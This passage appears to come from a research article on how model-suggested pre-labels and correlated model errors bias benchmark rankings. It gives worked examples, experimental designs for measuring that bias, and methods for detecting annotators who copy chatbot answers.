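At the extreme, a team uses a model's answers as the key with no human check (a *u* of 100%). Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with existing test results. Each model that served as the key raised the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found reversed rankings when models judged written answers without a key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 51%. Across nine judges,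 models more similar to the judge got higher ratings even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Other kinds of label error often leave rankings almost intact. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the time and memory that programs need, cites HumanEval, a set of programming problems on which stricter tests cut scores by as much as 29% but barely changed the order of the models. The few reversals were between models that had almost tied. Errors unrelated to any model's answers shrink every lead by about the same proportion, so they rarely reverse one. *BigO(Bench)* makes an exception for cases where models have learned the labels' systematic errors from their training data. Approved pre-labels affect rankings in a similar way.

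### How often models make the same mistake

In the invented benchmark, A and B are both wrong on 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on half of them. This is close to what Kim and colleagues measured on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on Helm (71 models) and 42% of the time on a HuggingFace leaderboard (349 models). Picking wrong options at random would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture overlapped more. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when company and architecture differed.

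Some newer studies found higher rates of agreement on wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of patient cases, most of the seven systems chose the same wrong option in 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases, though the cases were selected for their difficulty. Smaller samples can be inconclusive. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 science questions. In one comparison, with only 12 questions that both models got wrong, the overlap in their wrong answers was not statistically significant.

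These differences have a fairly small effect on the gap between A and B. If B repeated A's answer on 42% of their joint errors, the gap would be 7.4 points. At 60% it would be 6.9, and at 87% it would be 6.1. Whether the models fail on the same questions matters more, because B is marked wrong wherever it answers correctly but the label is an approved error.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a measure that captures both kinds of overlap. It counts how often two models gave the same wrong answer, as a fraction of the cases in which at least one of them was wrong. For A and B, this is 50 out of 300, or 0.17. Four example pairs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, ranged from 0.02 to 0.47. If two models that are right 80% of the time overlapped as much as the highest of these pairs, A's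 lead would be about 4 points at most. At 0.02, with errors falling on unrelated questions, it would be about 10. The 38 models in the study included recent ones such as GPT-5.6, so the degree of similarity varies among current models. Pairs whose writing shared the least sequential structure, as measured by a compression program, had about half as many shared mistakes beyond chance as the most similar pairs.

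Model-shared bias can therefore change the order of models that had no part in the labelling. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, was only 0.07. Suppose a leading model drafted the labels for such a benchmark, and it and two rivals, one leading and one open-weight, were each right on 80% of the items. With the same reviewers as in the invented benchmark, the leading rival would finish about 3 points ahead of the open-weight one. On a second dataset, which covered safety, the contrast was weaker, and the Gemini judges shared about as many errors as the open-weight judges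 did.

The same correlation limits the benefit of taking pre-labels from a vote among several models. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Voting removes mistakes that only a few models make but keeps those that most of them share. A benchmark built from such votes would not favour any single model as strongly, but it would favour models that make the common mistakes over a model that avoids them.

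Models can make the same mistake because they follow the same convention. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry problem on which all four models gave the heat of a reaction per mole, while the reference answer was per gram. A reviewer used to the same convention might well approve the answer per mole. But the paper also found that on two of the six problems where the whole panel seemed to be wrong, the models' answer matched the reference in a different format and was wrongly marked as an error. A faulty key or faulty grading can therefore inflate the measured overlap between models.

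### Close scores near the ceiling

Wrong reference answers also limit the score a model can reach by answering correctly. The invented benchmark has 84 of them, so a model that is always right scores 91.6%, and a higher score requires matching some of the errors. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the phone has finished talking, estimates from 197 clips checked by one listener that 97.1% of its test labels are right. It warns that accuracy much above this would mean agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. Its best model scores 86.13%, and the paper concludes that label quality is not yet limiting the score. This is reasonable for the level of the score, but a ranking can be wrong well below the limit, as with A and B, which score 8 and 15 points below the invented benchmark's limit.

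Bias affects rankings more when scores are close together, which often happens near the top of the scale. Suppose A and B were both right on 95% of the questions, with the same reviewers and the same pattern of overlap. A would lead by 1.8 points. That is much less than 7.2, but the standard error of the gap also falls, to about 0.7 points, so the lead would still look real. If reviewers approved 69% of A's errors instead of 30%, the lead would be 4.2 points. Because A is right on 95% of the questions, a rival can be at most 5 points better, and rivals at the top of a leaderboard are often closer than that. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the differences between top models fall within the uncertainty of the evaluation. It notes that this can also happen at lower scores, so a benchmark on which the best models all score around 60% may be just as sensitive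 to a small bias.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) looked for faults in fifteen benchmarks and parts of benchmarks on which models already did very well, and found substantial error rates in many of them. The researchers examined questions on which at least one model disagreed with the reference answer. As the paper acknowledges, the resulting error counts are minimums, because this method would miss a wrong reference answer that every model gives, such as an incorrect pre-label that a reviewer approved and the other models repeat.

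### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Filtering a benchmark for difficulty creates a bias in the opposite direction. It also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because models that answer those questions correctly are marked wrong, which makes the questions look difficult.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions (5%) have a wrong reference answer. The filtering models match the reference answer on 80% of the 950 sound questions and on 5% of the faulty ones. The filter removes the questions they match, which leaves 190 sound questions and, on average, 47.5 faulty ones. The share of questions with a wrong reference answer rises from 5% to 20%, although no one has changed an answer.

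*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives this relationship as θ = π*c*/*f*, where π is the share of wrong labels before filtering, *c* the share of wrongly labelled items that survive, *f* the share of all items that survive, and θ the share of wrong labels among the survivors. In the example, θ = 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.2375 = 0.20. The share of wrong labels rises whenever the filter removes a larger share of correctly labelled items than of wrongly labelled ones.

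Guo tested this on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects. People had labelled these images again from scratch, and 11.1% of the original labels were wrong when compared with the new ones. Keeping only the images that one older classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong left a quarter of them, and 28% of those had wrong labels. Keeping only the images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong left 1,892, and 61% of those with a clear new label had been wrongly labelled. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what such a filter is meant to find.

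By Guo's equation, about 21% of the wrongly labelled images survived the strictest filter, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. The invented example assumes that 95% of wrongly labelled items survive, which is too high for a filter of 66 classifiers that were themselves trained on ImageNet labels. Wrongly labelled images still made up a far larger share of what remained, because the filter removed nearly all the correctly labelled ones.

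Strict filters therefore need a very clean pool of questions. *KMMMU* kept about 5% of its candidate questions after four models attempted them. If 1% of the candidates had wrong reference answers and all of them passed the filter, they would make up about a fifth of the final benchmark. If each model had a 10% chance of matching a wrong reference answer by chance, the share would be about 13%. The team had checked the pool by hand, so the true error rate may be much lower than 1%, but it would have to be well under 1% for the filter to be harmless.

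Faulty items also appear among questions that every model in a panel fails. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists 27 items on which all the text-generating models disagreed with the reference. When the researchers read them, they found that several were mislabelled. In one, the user had asked for an example of a LaTeX document, and an answer that only named a command was marked as better than one that supplied a full document.

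A filter also puts the models that it uses at a disadvantage. If the invented benchmark had perfect reference answers and kept only the questions that A fails, A would score 0% on the remaining 200 and B would score 50%, although they are equally good. For one of its tests, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests of factual accuracy, kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed, so that the filter would not single out the commercial models to be evaluated. This avoids the direct penalty, but other models with weaknesses similar to those of the five would still be at some disadvantage. Wrong reference answers also remain, whichever models do the filtering.

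When a team uses one model for pre-labels and another as a filter, the two biases can reinforce each other. Suppose the invented benchmark's team removes every question on which B matches the published reference answer. This leaves 236 questions, and 69 of them (29%) have wrong reference answers, up from 8.4% before the filter. Of those, 45 are A's own approved mistakes, so A scores 60% on the filtered benchmark although it is right on only 51% of the questions. If the team filtered with A instead, every approved mistake would disappear, because A matches them all. A would score zero on the remaining questions, and its 24 overturned right answers would make up 15% of them.

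## Setting up the labelling so that its bias can be measured

We know that Model A has an unfair lead of 7.2 points in the invented benchmark only because the example states which answers are right. A real team doesn't have that information, but it can still measure the lead if some labels come from people who never saw A's answers. These labels are easiest to collect while labelling is under way, so the team should decide before it starts who will see which suggestions.

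### Whether to pre-label at all

Pre-labels are worth considering only if they save time, and they don't always. Annotators of the Penn Treebank corrected tags in less than half the time they needed for hand tagging. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) reports a smaller saving on videos, about 23% (margin of error 12% to 33%). The online workers whom Schroeder and colleagues tested took longer with suggestions from either model, and a second set of conversations, from Boston, gave the same result. A team can find out whether pre-labels save time by timing a few dozen of its own items each way. If a question in the invented benchmark takes six minutes from scratch and three with a pre-label, pre-labelling cuts the work from 100 hours to 50.

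The team has to weigh those 50 hours against the bias. If two equally accurate models differ on 25% of the questions, the bias exceeds one percentage point once reviewers approve more than 4% of the wrong pre-labels. The workers in *Bias in the Loop* approved 18% of even the most visible kind of error. A team that wants to distinguish models whose scores are a few points apart should not show reviewers the answers of a model it will score, unless it measures the effect.

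The risk is smaller where wrong pre-labels are rare. If A were right on 99% of the items, an equally accurate model could differ from it on at most 2% of them, and an undercorrection rate of 30% would give A a lead of at most 0.6 percentage points. Pre-labelling also suits tasks in which the reviewer can check the suggestion against the source, such as copying a printed value or outlining a car. It works poorly for themes and topics, and for answers that depend on a counting rule the reviewers don't know well.

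### A random share of items without suggestions

The most direct design is to hide A's suggestions on a random share of the questions. The team still records A's answers to these questions, but people label the questions from scratch. Because the split is random, both groups of questions should be about equally hard. If A's lead over B is clearly larger where people saw A's answers, the suggestions are the likely cause.

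A's lead over B is a better measure than A's own score. People who work alone also make mistakes, which lower A's score in the unassisted group. If these mistakes are unrelated to either model, they lower B's score by about as much, so the lead changes little.

To work out how many questions it needs, the team can give each question a value of +1 if the benchmark marks only A correct, −1 if it marks only B correct, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is A's lead. In the assisted group, 14.2% of the questions have a value of +1 and 7.0% have a value of −1, so the average is 0.072 and the variance is 0.142 + 0.070 − 0.072² = 0.207. In the unassisted group, if people give the right answers, +1 and −1 each occur on 10% of the questions, so the average is 0 and the variance is 0.200.

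Researchers usually want a test at the 5% level with 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. The two conditions correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of questions in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.207 + 0.200) / 0.072² ≈ 615

The same test on A's own score (83.6% against 80%) would need about 1,800 questions in each group to reach 80% power. The invented benchmark has only 1,000 questions in total, so even an equal split would leave too few in each group.

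| Questions without suggestions | Questions with suggestions | Chance of detecting the 7.2-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 33% |
| 200 | 800 | 53% |
| 500 | 500 | 71% |
| 615 | 615 | 80% |

Detecting a bias half as large would take roughly four times as many questions. If a team leaves out the model's suggestions on 200 questions and finds no significant difference, it has learned little, because the margin of error is about 7 points either way.

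Labelling the same questions both ways is more efficient. One person checks A's answer, another answers the question from scratch, and the team compares A's lead under the two sets of labels. Most questions get the same label twice and add nothing to the difference, so the difference varies less by chance. In the example, about 200 questions would give 80% power, or slightly more questions would be needed if people answering from scratch make mistakes. The extra labels would take 20 hours, compared with 25 hours for leaving half the benchmark without suggestions.

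Both versions also require deciding who labels what. If everyone works on both assisted and unassisted items, differences between people mostly cancel out. But an annotator who has checked a hundred of A's answers may start using its methods, such as dividing by the new year's revenue, on the unassisted questions too. The two groups would then look more alike than they should. Schroeder and colleagues avoided this by giving each worker only one kind of screen, but that takes more people because differences between workers then add noise. Having everyone do the unassisted items first also prevents the carry-over, but it mixes the effect of practice with the effect of assistance, as in the Penn Treebank experiment.

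The unassisted items must also stay unassisted throughout review. If a second reviewer or an adjudicator sees A's answer, it can still influence the label.

### An answer before the suggestion

In an answer-first design, the annotator records an answer, then sees the model's answer and may revise their own. *WhoSaidIt*, by a team at the language-learning company Duolingo, used this design to label attributes such as a speaker's age and diet. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the model and annotator disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

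Looking at the model's answer afterwards can catch things that people overlook. Duolingo's older labels were assigned by people in batches of more than 10,000. When these annotators marked an attribute as present, they were mostly right, but they often missed about half of the cases in the final labels. For example, they missed the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which the model had correctly marked as a sign of a vegetarian speaker. The figure of one half probably overstates how much people miss, because the team deliberately picked many items on which the model contradicted the old labels, and had also changed the guidelines since those labels were assigned.

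Having a label for every item from before and after the suggestion helps the team measure bias. They can score A and B against the first labels and then the final ones, and any growth in A's lead comes from the changes people made after seeing A's answer. *WhoSaidIt* did not measure whether its design reduced anchoring.

The design saves no time, because annotators do the full work before they see the model's suggestion. They may also rush their first answer if they know a suggestion is coming. The design also corrects errors unevenly, because people mostly reconsider answers that differ from the model's. Suppose that annotators get 100 of the 1,000 questions wrong at first, and that 20 of these wrong answers match A's. After seeing A's answers, they fix 60 of the other 80. The benchmark now has 40 wrong reference answers instead of 100, but half of them match A's mistakes, up from a fifth.

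### Choosing the pre-labelling model

A team that wants to pre-label every item can take the suggestions from model A for a random half of the items and from model B for the rest. Each model would lead by 7.2 points on the half it pre-labelled. A's lead over B would therefore differ by 14.4 points between the halves, and the team would need only about 160 questions in each half to detect that difference. Across the whole benchmark the two advantages would cancel out, and both models would score 80%.

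A third model that is just as good, and overlaps with A and B as much as they overlap with each other, would still finish 3.6 points behind both. Comparing the halves also misses any mistakes that A and B share, so the two models should be as unrelated as possible. Both effects appear in the parser scores that Berzak and colleagues reported. If each parser had supplied half of the labels, Turbo would have averaged 86.8% and RBG 86.4%. The two are also almost level on the human-made answers, but each would have scored more than four points above its result on those answers.

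The pre-labels can come from **a model outside the comparison**, so that no competitor gets credit for repeating its own mistakes. This costs nothing extra, but the team can't easily guarantee that the model stays outside, because other people can test it once the benchmark is public. Related models, such as others from the same company, also get credit for mistakes they share with it. If the team picks an older model to be safe, reviewers will see more wrong answers. A model that is right on only 70% of the questions would leave 90 approved errors, compared with A's 60, if reviewers again approved 30% of the wrong answers. The team also can't measure the bias with this design alone, so it needs some items labelled without assistance.

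**No suggestions on hard items.** A team can hide the pre-label wherever it is likely to be wrong, for example where two models disagree, much as Berzak and colleagues proposed for parsers. In the invented benchmark, A and B differ on 250 questions, which include 150 of A's 200 errors. If people answer these from scratch, the only wrong pre-labels they see are the 50 that A and B share. At the usual rate, they would approve 15. A would have no advantage over B, though both would still have an advantage over a model that avoids those mistakes. The team cannot measure the remaining bias by comparing questions with and without suggestions, because those without are harder by design.

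The table compares the designs on the 1,000 questions, at six minutes to answer from scratch and three to check.

| Design | Hours of work | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-labels | 100 | No suggestions to measure | Cost |
| Pre-labels on everything | 50 | Nothing | Unknown bias |
| Random half without suggestions | 75 | Both kinds of bias | Needs many items |
| 200 questions labelled both ways | 70 | Both kinds of bias | Needs different people for each label |
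| Answer first, then suggestion | Over 100 | Effect of the later suggestion | Hasty first answers |
| Two models at random | 50 | Model-specific bias only | Misses shared mistakes |
| Model that nobody will score | 50 | Nothing | Relatives of the model benefit |
| No suggestions where models disagree | At least 63 | Nothing | Shared mistakes remain |

Teams can combine these methods by drawing pre-labels at random from two models and also having people answer 200 questions from scratch. This would take about 70 hours and measure both the bias specific to each model and the bias the models share.

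### Less noise or less disagreement

Many items have more than one part to label, and a model's suggestions can affect the parts differently. Gutiérrez and colleagues studied this with surveillance-style videos. Annotators marked when each event started and ended, named it and said whether it was normal or abnormal. Eighteen university volunteers each labelled ten videos, five with suggestions and five without. Nobody saw a video twice, and each of the 30 videos received six annotations.

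Average agreement between annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67 when they saw suggestions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The suggestions may have removed arbitrary differences of a second or so in where people placed the start of an event, or people may have given up their own interpretation of the event. To distinguish between these explanations, Gutiérrez and colleagues measured times and labels separately.

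| Differences between annotators | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of start times | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Spread of end times | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| Variety of event names (entropy) | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Variety of normal/abnormal labels (entropy) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Variance in the number of events | 0.72 | 1.26 |

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same label and rises as labels become more varied. The suggestions made the times much more uniform but left the variety of labels almost unchanged. With the suggestions, people differed more in how many events they marked, perhaps because some split the suggested segments while others kept or merged them.

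The edit logs also show that annotators actively revised the model's suggestions. They changed the label on half of the suggested segments and left only 24% unchanged. But they deleted none, so every event the model proposed remained in some form. A person starting from raw footage might have left some of these events out.

This is encouraging but doesn't rule out bias in the labels. Entropy measures how varied the labels are, and labels can move towards the model's choices without becoming less varied. Gutiérrez and colleagues also compared each annotation with a consensus of all six annotations of that video and found almost the same agreement with and without suggestions. But the consensus included the assisted annotations, so any influence of the model would have affected it too. A more direct test would run the model on every video, hide its output from half of the annotators, and check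 whether the other half's labels are closer to it. The study was a small pilot with one model, but its approach of analysing times and labels separately is useful for any benchmark that scores both. More uniform start times may be a real improvement, although they can still favour the pre-labelling model if the benchmark rewards exact start times.

### What to record for each item

The team can't make any of these comparisons if it keeps only the final labels. The table shows what to record, using as an example the revenue question in a case where the second reviewer notices the mistake.

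| Record | Revenue question | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-label | 16.7% | Shows which answer people could have copied |
| Model version, prompt and settings | Model A, March version | Shows whether the model in the test is the one that made the suggestion |
| Assigned group, and who saw the pre-label | With suggestion; reviewers 4 and 11, adjudicator 2 | Separates dependent from independent review |
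| First answer of each person | 16.7%; 20% | Shows who caught the error |
| Final answer | 20% | Serves as the reference answer |
| Time spent | 20 seconds; 150 seconds | Helps to find approvals that were too fast for a real check |
| Edits | Reviewer 11 replaced the value | Shows whether people changed part of a label or all of it |
| Reason for the change | Wrong denominator | Separates real corrections from changes of format or taste |

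The team should store A's pre-labels for unassisted items too. Otherwise it can't check whether people who saw A's answers agreed with them more often than people who didn't. If A might change during the project, the team should use the same version for all pre-labels.

Reasons for corrections are easiest to analyse when reviewers choose from a short list, such as wrong value, broken rule, wrong format or unclear question. Asking for a reason adds work to every correction, so a single click is safer than a written explanation, because workers in *Bias in the Loop* made fewer corrections when each one took more effort. Review times need careful interpretation, since a quick approval may be right when the answer is obvious.

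### Chatbots in the unassisted group

All designs that rely on unassisted labels can fail if annotators secretly ask a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot is A, which leads B by 25 points on the questions where people copy its answer. If people copy 1% of the unassisted answers, the comparison between groups shows a bias of 7.0 points instead of 7.2, which hardly matters. If they copy 10%, it shows 4.7 points, and the team needs more than twice as many questions to detect it. At 29%, the bias seems to disappear because A has the same unfair lead in both groups. If the chatbot is a different model, the unassisted answers favour that model and its relatives.

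Estimates of how many crowd workers use language models vary widely. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) put the share at 33% to 46%, but the workers' task was to summarise scientific abstracts, which is easy to hand to a chatbot. In a survey of about 800 people on Prolific, an online research platform, nearly a third said they had used language models for open-ended questions at least sometimes (Stanford Graduate School of Business). *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared keystrokes with answer length for 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% had submitted text that they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter them.

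The best recent evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, and matched them with 712,930 submissions by the same workers. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1.0% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it on a study at least once. Estimates vary partly because some are based on the share of workers and others on the share of submissions. The 1.0% figure may be too low because most of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not collect. It may be too high for Prolific as a whole because the sample excluded people who seldom use ChatGPT.

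A benchmark team still can't assume a rate of 1%. Workers used ChatGPT more often on submissions that took longer and paid more, which would probably include answers to hard questions about company accounts. Five percent of the workers were responsible for 64% of the affected submissions. In a team of ten annotators, one person who copies everything would spoil a tenth of the unassisted labels. Multiple-choice labels are also at risk, since about half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers.

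Professional annotators also use AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors who rate or review chatbot answers. Two of them knew of people who had lost the work for using AI. Fully automated respondents seem less common. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and has not released the detection tool to outside researchers.

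Rules and obstacles help to some extent. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found that asking workers not to use language models, and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved their use, from around 30%. A ban has little force if breaking it has no consequences. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions with a payment decision in which the worker had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions, and the researchers had paid for all 60. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that banning language models may give some workers the idea of using one.

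Asking workers afterwards whether they used AI probably misses most cases. In a separate survey by Sehgal and colleagues, 11% of Prolific workers said they had ever used AI on a study, and a method that hid individual answers gave an estimate of 14%. About 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the workers whose histories the researchers saw, at least 43% of everyone surveyed had used it on a study.

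Ordinary quality checks can make the problem worse. Participants flagged by the keystroke study outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a team that keeps its most accurate annotators may keep the ones who use a chatbot. Automatic detectors rely on features of written text, so they can't check ticked boxes. Even for written work, OpenAI's contractors have instructions not to use these detectors because they are unreliable.

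**Records of behaviour** are more useful for short labels. For a dataset of posts about well-being, *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) flagged annotators who copied an item's text, then excluded the affected annotations. This check misses anyone who photographs the screen or types the question into a phone. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) could distinguish people who handed a whole writing or programming task to AI from those who did it themselves, while flagging under 0.5% of the genuine work. It did not cover labelling, and it could not reliably identify people who used AI for only part of a task.

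**Comparing annotators' labels with a chatbot's** can reveal copying. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the team asks a chatbot to label the same items. If the task is to mark comments as toxic or harmless, the method takes only the comments that the chatbot calls toxic and checks whether two annotators agree more often on the same comment than on two different ones. Careful annotators do, because they both respond to details that the chatbot's label leaves out. Someone who copies the chatbot answers "toxic" every time, so they agree with another annotator equally often in both comparisons, and their score, which is the difference between the two rates, is close to zero.

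Zhang and colleagues' method was good at identifying simulated cheats on two datasets of subjective labels. It needs labels that recur across many items, so it would not work directly on the revenue question. It can also fail when people form their own view and then blend it with the chatbot's.

The team should apply the same exclusion rule to both groups. If it removes suspicious labels only from the unassisted group, it may remove mostly hard questions, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. Having another person relabel the affected questions, instead of removing them, avoids this. Chatbot use is also easier to prevent when the unassisted group is small. In the example, answering 200 questions from scratch takes 20 hours, which is short enough for people to do the work in a supervised room without access to a chatbot.

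## Measuring the bias in a finished dataset

Many finished benchmarks have no questions that were set aside for people to label without model suggestions. Researchers can still look for signs of bias using only the published labels and several models' answers. Edit logs add some information. The strongest evidence requires new labels, but 200 can be enough.

### Comparing the ranking with other benchmarks

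The easiest check is whether the pre-labelling model ranks higher on this benchmark than on similar ones that people labelled without help. In the invented benchmark, A leads B by 7.2 points although the two are equally good. Suppose they tie on another 1,000 questions about company accounts that people answered from scratch. A's lead then differs by 7.2 points between the two sets, with a standard error of about 2, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

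In *Potential and Limits of Using Post-edits as Reference Translations for MT Evaluation*, Popović, Arčan and Lommel (2016) made this kind of comparison with four translation programs, two rule-based and two statistical, meaning that they learn from existing translations. All four translated the same 653 news sentences, mostly between German and English, and professional translators corrected each program's output. Each corrected version served as the reference translation for scoring all four programs. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.

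| Reference translation | Statistical 1 | Statistical 2 | Rule-based 1 | Rule-based 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected from Statistical 1 | 41.0 | 25.8 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Corrected from Statistical 2 | 27.8 | 35.4 | 21.2 | 19.7 |
| Corrected from Rule-based 1 | 22.4 | 19.4 | 46.6 | 25.9 |
| Corrected from Rule-based 2 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 28.8 | 41.3 |
| Translated independently | 12.7 | 11.4 | 12.0 | 10.6 |

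Every program ranks first when its own corrected output is the reference, even Statistical 2, which people ranked last of the four. Each program also scores higher against a reference made from the output of the other program of its type than against references from the other type. A check on a benchmark should therefore include models of the same type as the pre-labelling model, because they may also have moved up in the ranking.

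The size of the gaps between systems matters as well as their order, because if the pre-labelling model really is the best, bias can widen its lead but can't improve its rank. People ranked Rule-based 1 first, followed by Rule-based 2, Statistical 1 and Statistical 2. Scoring against the reference corrected from Rule-based 1 gives the same order, but it puts Rule-based 1 almost 21 points ahead of Rule-based 2, while the two are only 1.4 points apart when scored against the independent reference.

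The main weakness of this check is that A may really be better at this kind of question. One way to judge this is to calculate how far each of 20 models exceeds the score its results elsewhere predict. If all 20 were equally likely to have the largest surplus, A would have it 5% of the time. But if the team chose A because it was good at company accounts, A was more likely than the others to come top even if the labels were unbiased.

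Both benchmarks should also use the same scoring method. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair but did considerably worse when people judged the translations. Biased references can't fully explain this, because three of the five metrics in the usual automatic ranking don't use a reference.

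### Questions on which other models reject the label

A suspicious ranking doesn't show which labels are wrong. The team can find possible errors by looking for questions on which several models give the same answer and the published label is different.

The team should leave A out of this panel. A matches the label wherever reviewers approved its answer, so a panel that includes A can never agree on a different answer where the approved one is wrong. In the invented benchmark, A and B give the same answer, different from the label, on 56 questions, none of which is among the 60 approved errors. On 21 of the 56, reviewers had overturned a correct answer. On the other 35, the label is correct and both models make the same mistake.

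A panel of B and a third model, C, would do better. Suppose C, like B, is right on half of A's errors and repeats A's answer on a quarter of them, and that B and C otherwise err independently. Both would give the right answer on 15 of the 60 approved errors and on about 18 of the 24 overturned right answers. Both would also repeat A's mistake on about 9 questions where reviewers had corrected it. A person therefore has to check every question the panel flags, and the panel will miss most of the approved errors.

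*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman et al., 2026) used a panel like this to correct a benchmark that tests which sense of a word is meant, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. Models picked out suspicious labels, and three professional lexicographers independently reviewed those items. Under a two-out-of-three rule fixed in advance, the team changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no answer.

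This is an efficient way to find errors, but it can't show how many remain, because it misses those where the models agree with the wrong label. The corrections may also raise the models' scores more than a review of randomly chosen labels would. Checking a random sample of the items that the panel did not flag would show what the panel missed. Philippov and colleagues mention an earlier project that used model disagreement to select examples for annotators from TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations, and added a control sample.

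### What edit logs can and cannot show

If the team kept its edit logs, it can work out how often reviewers accepted A's answers. The rate in the invented benchmark is 83.6%. Reviewers may accept most labels because the labels are right or because the reviewers barely check them. The table shows three combinations that give about the same rate on 1,000 questions.

| A's accuracy | Wrong pre-labels approved | Right pre-labels changed | Acceptance rate | Wrong reference answers |
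|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0% | 3% | 84% | 26 |
| 80% | 30% | 3% | 84% | 84 |
| 60% | 64% | 3% | 84% | 274 |

The acceptance rate also leaves out labels that nobody proposed, so a reviewer can accept every proposed label in a text and still leave the labelling badly incomplete. The workers whom Ding and colleagues hired to check links to Wikipedia could not add missing ones. Depending on the dataset, between 10% and 70% of the names with approved links had no link in the official answers.

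**Review times** can expose approvals that were too quick for a real check. Long times are harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have worked hard or left the desk. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) recorded how long people took to correct machine translations, but left the times out of its analysis because it could not verify that people had done the editing as requested.

An edit doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the whole answer, either. A reviewer might change "16.7" to "16.7%" without noticing that the number itself is wrong.

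Comparing A's score on accepted items with its score on edited ones is uninformative when edits replace the answer. A matches the label on every accepted item and on no edited item, so it scores 100% and 0% however good the reviewers are. Using B's scores avoids this circularity but has another problem, shown in the table. In the table's last two rows, reviewers also change 3% of A's right answers.

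| Reviewers | B's score on accepted items | B's score on edited items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 87.5% | 50.0% | 37.5 points |
| Approve 30% of A's wrong answers | 83.0% | 42.7% | 40.3 points |
| Approve 60% of A's wrong answers | 79.1% | 38.5% | 40.7 points |

B does much worse on edited items even when the reviewers are perfect, because questions that A gets wrong tend to be hard for B too. Doubling the undercorrection rate from 30% to 60% changes the difference by less than half a point.

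**Comparing reviewers** is more informative if questions were assigned to them at random, for example through a shared queue. Suppose a strict reviewer approves 10% of A's wrong answers, a lenient one approves 60%, and both change 3% of A's right answers. Their acceptance rates are 79.6% and 89.6%. A leads B by 2.2 points on the strict reviewer's questions and by 14.7 points on the lenient reviewer's. If each reviewer has 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between these leads is about 3 points.

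Reviewers can also differ in how many right answers they change, but this has much less effect on A's lead. If these changes caused the whole 10-point difference in acceptance, A's lead would vary by only about 1.3 points, because B would also be marked wrong on most of the same questions. A lead that grows steeply with the acceptance rate is therefore evidence that reviewers approved A's errors. The comparison fails if the team sent hard questions to its best reviewers. It also can't measure the total bias, because even the strictest reviewer may approve some of A's mistakes.

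### Re-labelling a random sample

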